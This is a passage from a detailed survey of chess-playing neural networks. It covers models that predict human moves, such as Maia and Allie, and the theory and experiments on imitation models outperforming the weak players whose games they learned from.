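Monroe and Chalmers give an example of how precisely a network can judge a position without searching. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Black could trap a white rook by advancing a pawn. Their 240M network gave that move its highest probability, 37%, and estimated Black's chance of winning at 40%. They then removed a white pawn so that the advance no longer trapped the rook. The move's probability fell below 5% and Black's chance of winning to 17%, even though Black was now a pawn better off. A network that relied on rough resemblance to a remembered position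 would probably not have reacted like this.

In another game between the two engines, Leela reached a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break down. The 240M network assigned a probability of 93% to the only drawing move and estimated a 76% chance of a draw. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its advantage at seven pawns. The network had learned from the results of Leela's games, which probably included fortresses that held. Labels based on results can therefore contain information that even a very long search misses. Monroe and Chalmers chose these positions to illustrate their network's strengths, so the examples don't show how often it performs this well.

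Mészáros and colleagues followed their model through training. It first learned to move only its own pieces, then to make legal moves on ordinary boards and, somewhat later, on the types of board they had removed from its data. None of its training labels gave a legal move on such a board, so it must have extended what it learned from other boards. Its weaker results in Chess960 show that good judgement carries over less reliably than knowledge of the rules.

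DeepMind's and Leela's results can't show that planning ability emerges from training on games alone, because searches produced the labels or the games that these networks learned from. The results still support a narrower claim, that a network trained only to predict search outputs can acquire much of a planner's competence and use it in positions that the planner never examined. The labels contain none of the searches' intermediate steps, so if such a network looks ahead before selecting a move, it had to develop that process during training.

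## Models that predict human moves

A network can learn to predict human moves from games between people, without any labels from an engine. Lichess offers many millions of these games for free. The players planned their moves, but only as well as people can in a few seconds or minutes, and the training data includes none of their reasoning. If the network plays well, the explanation can't be that its labels came from a superhuman search.

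Researchers have built most of these networks to play like people rather than to win, and judge them mainly by accuracy, which is how often the network's most probable move is the one the person made.

### Maia and its nine rating bands

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks adapted from Leela's design. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. A Maia network receives the current position and each player's previous six moves. It plays the move it predicts a person is most likely to make, without any search.

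For each band, the test used 10,000 other games. It left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The table shows where several versions of each program reached their highest accuracy.

| Predictor | Best accuracy | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
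| Stockfish, search depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Limiting Stockfish's search weakens its play but doesn't make it more similar to a weak human's. Every limited version predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players. Each Maia network was most accurate for players rated near the band it was trained on. The lowest accuracy of any Maia network within these bands was 46%, the same as Leela's highest.

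Maia also predicts mistakes. According to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind the project, when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. No network could do this if weaker players mixed good moves with random blunders, so some of the difference between an 1100-rated and a 1900-rated player is regular enough to learn.

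McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also added a tree search of ten steps. Accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and longer searches made no difference. They concluded that search, though important for playing well, makes predictions of human moves less accurate.

### One network for all ratings

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions. They might predict that players find a good move at one rating, miss it at the next and find it again at the one after that. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings as input. The opponent's rating matters because people may play more cautiously or more aggressively against someone stronger.

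Maia-2 reached an average accuracy of 53.3% on its own test set, compared with 51.4% for the best of the original networks. It was also more consistent, with the probability it gave to the correct move rising steadily with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 4.07 equally likely moves (about 2.0 bits per move), down from 4.67 (about 2.2 bits).

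Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *Transcendence*, took an approach closer to language modelling in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Their model, Allie, reads a game as a sequence of moves, one token each, and predicts the next move. It has 355 million parameters, most of which started from the weights of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. It learned from 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022.

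Allie's input begins with a token for each player's rating. The model learns one token for a very weak player and one for a very strong player, and a player rated $k$ gets a blend of the two:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

A rating of 1750 gives an equal mixture of the weak and strong tokens, and a rating of 2500 gives one part weak to four parts strong. Blending lets the model learn about each rating from games at other ratings, because there would be too few games to train a separate token for every rating.

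Maia-3 uses a similar blend with the Chessformer architecture. Monroe and colleagues trained it on blitz games from 2023 to mid-2025 and tested it on Allie's 884,049 test positions, which come from 2022.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92M in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23M | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355M | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355M | 55.9% |
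| Maia-3, small | 5M | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23M | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79M | 57.1% |

The smallest Maia-3 network nearly matches Allie without search, although it has a seventieth as many parameters.

Knowing the earlier moves also helps a model predict the next one. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position, reasoning that it contains nearly everything a player needs to choose a move and that history seemed to have little effect on people. Monroe and colleagues tested this with their small network. Its accuracy rose from 54.0% without earlier positions to 55.4% with seven, and providing 31 brought no further gain. The benefit shrank as players' ratings rose.

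### Why accuracy stays far below 100%

An accuracy of 57% may sound low for the best predictor available, but people are inconsistent. As CSSLab notes, even the same person might choose differently on meeting a position twice. Let $p(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a player of a given rating makes move $a$ in position $s$. A predictor that names one move per position can do no better than

$$\text{maximum accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a\, p(a \mid s)\right]$$

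where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over the test positions. If players in some position choose three moves 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a perfect predictor names the first and is right half the time. Another player of the same rating would match the choice only 38% of the time ($0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2$).

Information about the player raises the maximum accuracy a predictor can reach. Suppose half of the players are attackers, who choose three moves 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, while the others choose the same moves 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart from their earlier moves will be right 80% of the time for the attackers and 50% for the others, or 65% overall, compared with 50% for one that can't. This improvement requires no new knowledge of which move is good, so ratings and earlier moves can improve a model's predictions without making it a better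 player.

Nobody can directly measure the maximum accuracy of human move prediction, because most positions after the opening occur only once. Monroe and colleagues suspect that Maia-3 is already close to this maximum at low and middle ratings, where its accuracy levels off at around 50%. They argue that weak players' moves are simple to model but erratic, while strong players' moves are more consistent but based on reasons that are harder for a network to reproduce. In their scaling results, a larger network improved predictions of strong play several times more than predictions of weak play, which fits this explanation.

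### What a network can learn from human games alone

Allie had to learn the rules of chess from its training games. Its most probable move was legal in essentially every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random legal moves. In the random games, the figure fell to 96.6% when the king was in check, where the rules allow the fewest moves.

Because Allie receives the whole game, it can in principle detect repeated positions, which DeepMind's network cannot. When a person repeated a position for the third time, Allie predicted the move 92% of the time. This doesn't show that it learned the draw-by-repetition rule, because players shuffling their pieces back and forth are easy to predict without it.

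Allie also learned to predict the result of the game from each position, using only the final results as labels. Its estimates correlated with the results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did after searching a million positions. Allie had the advantage of being given the players' ratings, but its accuracy still counts against Goldberg's expectation that a network would have difficulty learning which positions are good from results alone. Misleading results tend to cancel out over 91 million games.

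These estimates describe what happens when people play on. CSSLab warns in *Maia-3*, the code release for the newer model, that the model's win probabilities predict human results and are not search evaluations. A position that is winning only with a difficult sacrifice may be bad for most players rated 1100, and an accurate predictor should give them a low win probability there.

### Playing strength against people

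Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested Allie and Maia in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. For each group of opponents, they calculated a performance rating, which is the rating that would best explain the model's score against that group. An ideal imitator's performance rating would match its opponents' ratings at every level.

| Player | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
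|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest band) | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling moves at the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, top move at a rating of 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie with the same amount of search on every move | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with more search where people think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, none of these models could match strong players. Allie scored 11% against people rated above 2400 when it sampled its moves at temperature 1. Setting its rating to 2500 and always playing the most probable move helped, but it still lost 75% of its games against them. Sutskever had suggested that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to someone more capable than anyone in its data. Allie played below the level it was set to, even though its data included players at that level.

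A small search closed the gap. The last version in the table examined 50 lines per move on average, with more in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer. Its performance rating was 268 points higher than that of the version that played the top move, a lead that corresponds to scoring about 82%. (The team calls 2500 grandmaster level, but this is a Lichess blitz rating, and most grandmasters are rated higher there.)

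Allie's prediction accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Two players can therefore predict human moves almost equally well yet differ in strength by hundreds of points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which missing one move was enough to lose a game but hardly affected the average loss.

The performance ratings in the table can only be compared within a column. The version set to 2500 plays the same way against everyone, but its rating was 1799 against weak players and 2260 against strong ones. Ratings in this study evidently moved toward the opponents' level, perhaps because upsets were more common than the Elo formula predicts.

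### The Maia bots and their training bands

Three of the Maia networks play on Lichess as bots. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues wrote in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each Maia plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compared Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

The ratings support this at the bottom of the range but not at the top. Against players rated about 1100, Maia performed at 1251. The bot that runs Maia 1900 had a blitz rating of 1644 in one snapshot of its Lichess profile and 1686 in a later one. A player rated 1686 would score about 18% against a player rated 1950, the middle of Maia 1900's training band.

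Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, drew the same conclusion from the bots' ratings. The weakest Maia seemed to outperform the players it imitated, but the bots' ratings rose much less from one version to the next than the ratings of the players they were trained on. The strongest Maia was clearly weaker than the players it imitated except in bullet games, where people have little time to plan and rely more on intuition.

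Maia's performance rating of 2138 against players rated about 2500 seems to contradict this, since Maia 1900 is the network nearest to those players in rating. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1686 would score only about 1% against them, but Maia scored 12.5% against people rated above 2400. The upward pull in that study probably explains part of the difference. The bot's profile rating is likely the better guide because it comes from years of play, though it may be somewhat low if regular opponents have learned to exploit the bot's predictable moves.

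Likewise in Go, according to Jacob and colleagues, networks that only imitate people had reached at most a middling expert level on online servers, even when they learned from the games of top experts.

### When better prediction and better play part ways

Jacob and colleagues also revisited the finding that search makes Maia's predictions worse. They used the same kind of tree search as Leela and varied the constant $c$. A high $c$ keeps the search mostly to moves that people would consider, and lowering it gives more weight to the search's estimates of which moves win. The table shows the results for Maia 1900 with 50 search steps per move.

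| Setting | Accuracy on 1900-rated players | Score against Maia without search |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – |
| $c = 10$ | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| $c = 5$ | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| $c = 2$ | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| $c = 1$ | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| $c = 0.5$ | 52.4% | 94.4% |

A well-tuned search improved both prediction and play, so the earlier result doesn't hold for search in general. As $c$ falls below 2, however, the player keeps getting stronger while its predictions get worse. At $c = 0.5$, it easily beats the original but is worse at predicting human moves.

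The best setting improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. The benefit tended to grow with the time players had. For 1900-rated players, it was about 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in the slowest games tested, though few of those were available. Jacob and colleagues think planning helps the predictor more in these cases because stronger players plan more deeply and people plan more when they have time.

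This is some of the best evidence for the reply to Sutton, because it shows that looking ahead can reduce the error in predicting someone who looks ahead. It doesn't show that training on prediction alone will produce that ability, since Jacob and colleagues added the search by hand. Maia-3 improved most over earlier models at predicting very strong players, where it beat the best searchless predecessor by up to 5 percentage points and also did better than Allie with search. Its network may have learned some of what search provided, or it may just recognise more patterns. Monroe and colleagues evaluated it as a predictor, and we can't tell from its accuracy alone how strongly it plays.

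Strong programs can be poor predictors of human moves. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing against itself. The versions ranged from upper-amateur to superhuman strength and matched professionals' moves about 35%, 43% and 43% of the time, while a network trained to imitate professionals matched 57.8%.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports a similar gap in chess. Leela's network BT4, which plays very well without search, matched 41% of the human moves in Allie's test games, compared with 56% for Allie. BT4 did not receive the players' ratings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 percentage points.

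BT4 seems to have much of the knowledge needed to predict human moves, despite its low accuracy. Siu and Istead left its parameters unchanged and added new layers that take in a written description of the game, such as the players' ratings and the opening. After these layers were trained on about 67 million human moves, far fewer than Maia-2 needed, the combined model matched 55% of moves. Much of what a network learns about chess is evidently useful both for playing well and for predicting people, though the network has to use it differently for each.

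### Language models that learned chess from text

Written game records also appear in the text that general language models train on. *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020), an early experiment, further trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 2.8 million games. The model produced recognisable openings, but its play weakened later in the game, and about 10% of its moves were illegal and had to be filtered out by a separate program. The game records it generated had some internal consistency, since the player with the higher stated rating won 70.9% of the time.

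OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct apparently learned to play chess as a by-product of predicting text. Given the record of a game so far, it continues the text with the next move. In the Allie team's test, it predicted 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia or Maia-2. Ruoss and colleagues measured its Lichess rating at 1755, mostly from games against bots, and found that it solved 66.5% of their puzzles. DeepMind's 270M network was rated 2299 against similar opponents, so the language model would be expected to score about 4% against it.

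This result is now out of date. Siu and Istead still chose GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as their comparison in 2026, citing a 2023 observation that newer GPT models often produced illegal moves. That observation is weak evidence about current models. For example, in tests by Pleiss and colleagues, GPT-5 played well-known positions accurately when it reasoned first.

These newer results are weaker evidence about prediction. After the text-prediction stage, developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The models can then write out candidate moves and likely replies before choosing, which is a kind of search in text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct names its move immediately, so its play depends much more directly on what it learned from predicting text. Its play is also imperfect evidence, because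 OpenAI tuned the model to follow instructions and has not disclosed how many chess games its training text contained.

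## When imitation beats the players it imitates

Networks that predict human moves usually play worse than the best people in their data, but the weakest Maia network seems to outplay the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues developed a theory of how this can happen and tested it by training networks only on the games of weak players. They call it transcendence when a model outperforms every expert who produced its training data, and they count anyone whose moves the model learns from as an expert, even a beginner.

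### Why perfect imitation gains nothing

Suppose that $k$ experts produced the data and that expert $i$ plays move $a$ in position $s$ with probability $f_i(a \mid s)$. A randomly chosen expert supplies the move for each training position, so the moves in the data follow the average of the experts' policies:

$$\bar{f}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(a \mid s)$$

A reward $r(s,a)$ measures how good each move is, for example by the chance of winning after it. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward, over a set of test positions, of a player that follows policy $f$. Transcendence then means that

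$$R(\text{model}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

The theory gives the model unlimited data and lets it represent any policy. Log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match those in the data, so this ideal model learns $\bar{f}$ exactly. If it chooses its moves with these probabilities (a temperature of 1), its reward is

$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A perfect imitator that samples moves at its learned probabilities earns the average of its experts' rewards, because sampling from the average policy is the same as picking an expert at random and letting that expert move. If three experts have average rewards of 50%, 55% and 60%, the model gets 55%. It therefore never beats its best expert, and it equals that expert only if all of them are equally good.

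This proof scores each position separately, but in a real game the same player makes a series of moves. Suppose a player needs two good moves in a row to win. Player A always finds the first and misses the second, and player B does the opposite, so both always lose. A model trained on both players' moves in both positions, without knowing who made which, would play each good move half the time. It would therefore win a quarter of its games, more than either player.

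A model that reads the whole game, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't get this benefit. It can identify player A from the first move, so it correctly predicts that A will miss the second. If it imitates complete games perfectly, its own games are a random mixture of A's and B's, and its results are again only average.

### Low temperature as a majority vote

The result changes when the model plays its most probable move instead of sampling. That move is the one the experts choose most often on average, so playing it amounts to a vote among them. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always playing the most probable move beats the best expert, then sampling from the same model also does so at every temperature below some positive value. This is because the model's average reward when sampling approaches its reward from always playing the most probable move as the temperature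 falls towards zero.

The simplest case has one expert, who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. Suppose there are 30 possible moves and the expert picks at random 90% of the time. The best move then has a probability of 13% (10% from knowledge and 3% from luck), and every other move has 3%. The expert plays badly, but a model that has learned these probabilities and always picks the most likely move plays perfectly.

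Zhang and colleagues also consider experts who are good at different positions. Suppose there are ten experts, each of whom plays perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and at random in the rest. In any position, one of them knows the best move. When their move probabilities are averaged, that move again gets 13% and every other move gets 3%, so the vote is always right. The model can beat every expert only if it plays positions from at least two of these tenths, because otherwise one specialist could match it.

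Both results depend on experts who choose at random when they don't know the best move, which spreads their mistakes evenly over all the other moves. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, which is why Maia can predict many of them.

The paper defines temperature in an unusual way. Instead of raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$, as is usual, the proofs apply the softmax function to the probabilities themselves:

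$$f_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\bar{f}(a \mid s)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{\bar{f}(b \mid s)/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, this formula turns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% into 39%, 32% and 29%, while the usual method leaves them unchanged. At 0.1, it gives the top move 84%, while the usual method gives it more than 99%. Near zero, both methods always choose the most probable move, so the argument about voting holds for either. Zhang and colleagues describe a temperature of 1 in their experiments as the original distribution, which suggests that they used the usual method there.

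The networks write moves one character at a time, so the vote is over characters rather than whole moves. Suppose a network gives the pawn move e4 a probability of 40%, the knight move Nf3 35% and the knight move Nc3 25%. The letter N has a combined probability of 60%, so at a temperature near zero the network writes N and then plays Nf3, even though e4 was the most probable move. Such cases may be uncommon, but they make the experiment a slightly imperfect test of the theory.

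### Shared blunders

Whether a vote among experts helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. For example, three experts might each play the only good move in a position 40% of the time and a different blunder the other 60%. Their average policy gives the good move 40% and each blunder 20%, so a model that learns this average and plays its most probable move will always choose the good move, outplaying all three experts in that position.

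If all three experts tend to make the same blunder, the average gives the good move 40% and the blunder 60%. The model now always blunders, so it does worse than the experts, who find the good move 40% of the time. In both cases, sampling at a temperature of 1 would match the experts' 40%.

The model's choice is also more reliable than a single vote among the same people. If the three experts with different blunders each voted once, with ties broken at random, they would choose the good move only about half the time. A model trained on many of their games learns how often they choose each move, which is like counting a very large number of ballots. For the same reason, it is more likely to make a mistake they share.

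Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe, in *Multi-agent Team Formation*, trace this reasoning to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If independent voters choose between two options and are right more than half the time on average, a majority vote is more likely to be right than the individual voters are. A later extension covers any number of options, if each voter is more likely to choose the best option than any other.

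Marcolino and colleagues studied whether a team of different game programs could beat copies of the strongest one. These theorems can't explain such a result because they treat all voters alike. The researchers give an example with five programs and four equally common positions. The two best programs find the right move in three positions and the others in two, but three of the five are right in every position. A majority vote therefore always picks the right move, while any number of copies of the best program would fail in one position out of four. In experiments with the board game Go, a varied team did 7% better than a team of copies of Fuego, one of the strongest Go programs at the time.

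In *Diverse Randomized Agents Vote to Win*, Jiang, Marcolino and colleagues distinguish a game-playing program's fixed bias in judging positions from the random errors it makes when choosing moves. Voting among copies of one program removes the random errors but not the bias, so a team of copies keeps making mistakes however large it is. Under mild assumptions, a team of programs with different biases approaches perfect play as it grows.

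In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2011), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues found that three well-known shogi (Japanese chess) programs played better when they chose each move by majority vote than any of them did alone. These programs combine their choices during the game, whereas a network trained to imitate many people combines those people's choices during training and needs only one model to play.

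### Networks trained on weak players' games

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained separate networks on games between players rated below 1000, below 1300 and below 1500. Each network has 50 million parameters and learns from the written records alone, which include the result but not the players' ratings.

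Each network then played 100 games against Stockfish at each of three weakened settings (levels 1, 3 and 5). A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Zhang and colleagues repeated this test at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the 1000-capped network. The network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. At high temperatures, none of the networks surpassed its cap, as the proof about perfect imitation predicts.

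By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 would score about 93% against one rated 1000. The 1000-capped network therefore seems much better than the people it learned from, even though its training never rewarded it for winning.

### Where the improvement comes from

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games that the 1000-capped network played at near-zero temperature against Stockfish level 1. In each position, they compared the network's move with 100 moves sampled from it at a temperature of 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

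| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature improved the average chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move. This is a substantial gain, because the network made about 38 moves per game. But the gains can't simply be added up over a game, because Stockfish's estimates assume that later moves will be much better than the network's.

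The improvement was uneven, with a gain of more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that low temperature helps a lot in a few positions rather than a little in many, and suggest that weak players may play reasonably well until they blunder at a key moment. In one example, Black's rook shields the queen from attack, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss of material. As the temperature falls, the network settles on that move. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much of the total gain came from the positions with the largest improvements, so it is unclear how concentrated the benefit is.

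Low temperature can also weaken play, as in the earlier example, where it made the one saving move even rarer. But in these games, the most probable move was evidently right often enough for low temperature to help overall.

After about move 15, however, nearly every position occurs only once in the data, so no group of players has voted on it. The network has to estimate what players would do from other positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and a real game, but point out that the network's internal activity groups positions by features such as who is winning, which suggests that it can combine information from different games. For most of a game, the "vote" is therefore a prediction of how people would vote, and its quality depends on how well the network generalises.

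### How reliable are the ratings?

Nobody measured the networks directly against players rated near their caps. Zhang and colleagues first rated Stockfish's levels by playing them against three Maia bots on Lichess. The levels' ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. They then used these ratings to calculate the networks' ratings. Any error in the Maia bots' ratings, which come from games against other opponents, would therefore also affect the networks' ratings.

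The number of games adds more uncertainty. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on another searchless chess transformer, gives typical margins of about 70 Elo points for a rating based on 100 games and 50 points for 200. By the same scaling, 300 games would give a margin of about 40. Even combined with the uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings, that margin is small compared with the 1000-capped network's lead of about 450 points.

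A systematic error could matter more. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* cites a range of 1450 to 1560 for Stockfish's level 1, and the figure of 1552 is near the top. If the true rating were 1450 and the ratings for the other levels were also about 100 points too high, the 1000-capped network would still be far above its cap, but the 1300-capped network's lead would shrink from about 200 points to 100, so its result is less secure.

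The opponents were weaker levels of Stockfish, which add random errors to the play of a very strong engine, so they may blunder in different positions than people do. A network that does well against them might do better or worse against people with the same rating. A rating cap also doesn't guarantee that every player in the data was weak, since some low-rated accounts are new accounts of stronger players.

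Illegal moves probably make the networks look weaker than they are. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) studied similar networks of the same size, which lost a game as soon as they made one illegal move. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the networks' scores against Stockfish's weakest level rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. The rating-capped experiment allows five attempts at a legal move, but the extra attempts rarely help because at a temperature of 0.001 a network will nearly always repeat the same illegal move. Lichess doesn't let people make illegal moves, so they can't lose this way.

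Badanin's tests provide an independent check on the 1500-capped network. CHSM8 played it and won 163 games, drew 30 and lost 7, which implies a lead of about 363 points. CHSM8 was rated 1837 against Stockfish, so the 1500-capped network would be at about 1474. That rating is on Stockfish's scale, not Lichess's, and the networks could play only legal moves in these games, but the result is still consistent with the original finding that the network did not exceed its cap.

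### Why the 1500-capped network did not improve

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500-capped network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1000-rated player can be thought of as a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, voting removes most of the weakest players' errors but leaves the more systematic errors of better players.

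To test this idea, they took a million games from each dataset and looked at positions in which they had more than 100 recorded moves. They measured the variety of those moves by their entropy, divided by its highest possible value for the number of legal moves:

$$H(s) = \frac{-\sum_a f(a \mid s)\log_2 f(a \mid s)}{\log_2(\text{number of legal moves})}$$

Entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500, as the diversity explanation predicts.

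This evidence is fairly weak because low entropy can mean either that players share a mistake, which makes voting harmful, or that they mostly agree on the right move, which leaves little for voting to improve. In the example with three experts, the entropy before division is 1.92 bits if they have different favourite blunders and 0.97 bits if they share one. But it is only 0.47 bits for players who find the good move 90% of the time and all make the same blunder otherwise. The measurement also covers mainly openings and some endgames, because middlegame positions rarely recur often enough.

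Zhang and colleagues found more direct support for their explanation in a simple simulation. Five artificial experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a slightly different distortion of the correct rule. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the experts differed greatly and the temperature was low. This shows that diversity among experts can produce the effect, but it doesn't show that a lack of diversity limited the 1500-capped chess network.

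Badanin's matches count against another possibility, that 1500 is about the limit for a network of this size playing from written moves, which all three would reach regardless of the cap. CHSM8 led Chess-GPT, which has the same number of parameters, by only 166 points, so Chess-GPT seems to be about 200 points stronger than the 1500-capped network. Frisoni and colleagues report that Chess-GPT learned from Lichess games without a rating cap. The networks' training may also have differed in other ways, but a network of this size can evidently exceed 1500 when its data include stronger players.

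### Imitating stronger players

Voting does not always give a large advantage, so a network trained on grandmasters' games won't necessarily play better than any grandmaster. Frisoni and colleagues trained a separate version of Chess-GPT on the games of each of ten leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The players' average rating in these games was 2817. Against Stockfish's weakest level, the original network scored 54% and the ten new versions scored between 58% and 66%.

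*Out-of-distribution Tests* cites a range of 1350 to 1440 for this level, so a score of 66% corresponds to a rating of about 1500. Blocking illegal moves would add roughly 100 points. The grandmasters' ratings are on a different scale, and Frisoni and colleagues warn against comparing their results with ratings from other studies. But the gap is more than a thousand points, which is far too large for differences between scales to explain.

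The experiment doesn't fairly test voting among grandmasters, because each version learned mainly from one player and had only about 1,200 to 11,000 of that player's games. Frisoni and colleagues also trained versions starting from the three rating-capped networks. These did slightly better as the cap rose, but all did clearly worse than the versions based on Chess-GPT.

CHSM8 is a larger attempt, with 210 million parameters. Badanin trained it on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. A chess program supplied the legal moves, and the network always played the one it scored highest. Over 999 games, it reached a rating of 1837 on Stockfish's scale. Further training on 26 million games between players rated at least 2200 raised this to 1890. Badanin then adapted this model separately to the games of 14 top players, past and present, and all 14 versions stayed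 within 40 points of 1890.

We can't tell from these ratings whether CHSM8 is better than an average player in its data, because Stockfish's scale doesn't match Lichess's exactly. It is surely weaker than the top players whose games it learned from, so it does not show transcendence. Raising the minimum rating by 400 points improved the network by only 53 points, and some of that may come from the additional training. Without search, Allie and the strongest Maia networks likewise fell short of the stronger players they imitated.

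These results fit the idea that strong players make fewer random errors, which leaves less for a vote to correct. They also fit the simpler explanation that strong players find many of their moves through calculation that the network can't reproduce. The ideal theory rules out this second problem by assuming that the model always learns the experts' true probabilities. But a real network may assign too little probability to a difficult sacrifice even if most grandmasters would play it, and the vote then goes to a more obvious move. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations, which would require comparing players who make random errors equally often but calculate to different depths.

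### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. Denoising removes errors that differ from one expert to another, as in the voting theory. Selection gives more weight to experts in the areas they know best. Generalisation combines what different experts know to answer questions none could answer alone.

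Selection is possible when experts contribute more data about the things they know well. This breaks the assumption, used in the proof about perfect imitation, that every expert is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Let $g(i \mid s)$ be the probability that a move in position $s$ came from expert $i$. With two experts, $a$ and $b$, the model's average reward in a position is $g(a \mid s)\,r_s(a) + g(b \mid s)\,r_s(b)$, where $r_s$ is each expert's average reward there. Subtracting the reward of expert $a$ or expert $b$ shows that the model beats both only if

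$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}_s\big[g(b \mid s)\,(r_s(b)-r_s(a))\big] &> 0 \\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[g(a \mid s)\,(r_s(a)-r_s(b))\big] &> 0 \end{aligned}$$

Adding the two lines gives the condition that Abreu and colleagues state as a theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(r_s(a)-r_s(b))\,(g(a \mid s)-g(b \mid s))\big] > 0$$

The model can beat both experts only if each expert tends to supply more of the data where that expert is better. Meeting this condition does not guarantee that the model beats both.

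Suppose player A finds good moves 80% of the time in openings and 40% in endgames, while player B does the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of opening and endgame positions, both average 60%. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both players in each phase also averages 60% at a temperature of 1. But if A supplies three quarters of the opening moves and B three quarters of the endgame moves, the model finds good moves 70% of the time in both phases and beats both players, still at a temperature of 1.

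Something like this may happen in chess, since people often choose openings they know well and so supply more of the moves in those positions. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this effect. Their rating-capped networks did not exceed their caps at a temperature of 1, though they might have if the effect were large.

Mixture of Masters, by Frisoni and colleagues, combines five of the grandmaster networks and learns which two to weight most heavily at each step of its calculations, depending on the game so far. It scored about 69% against Stockfish's weakest level, compared with 66% for the best single-player network. It also beat combinations in which each part had learned from a random share of the grandmasters' games, so keeping the players separate seems to have helped. It did not outperform the grandmasters themselves.

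### Experiments with invented facts

Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms on networks trained on invented facts, such as relationships between fictional people and places. This let them control exactly each artificial expert's knowledge and mistakes.

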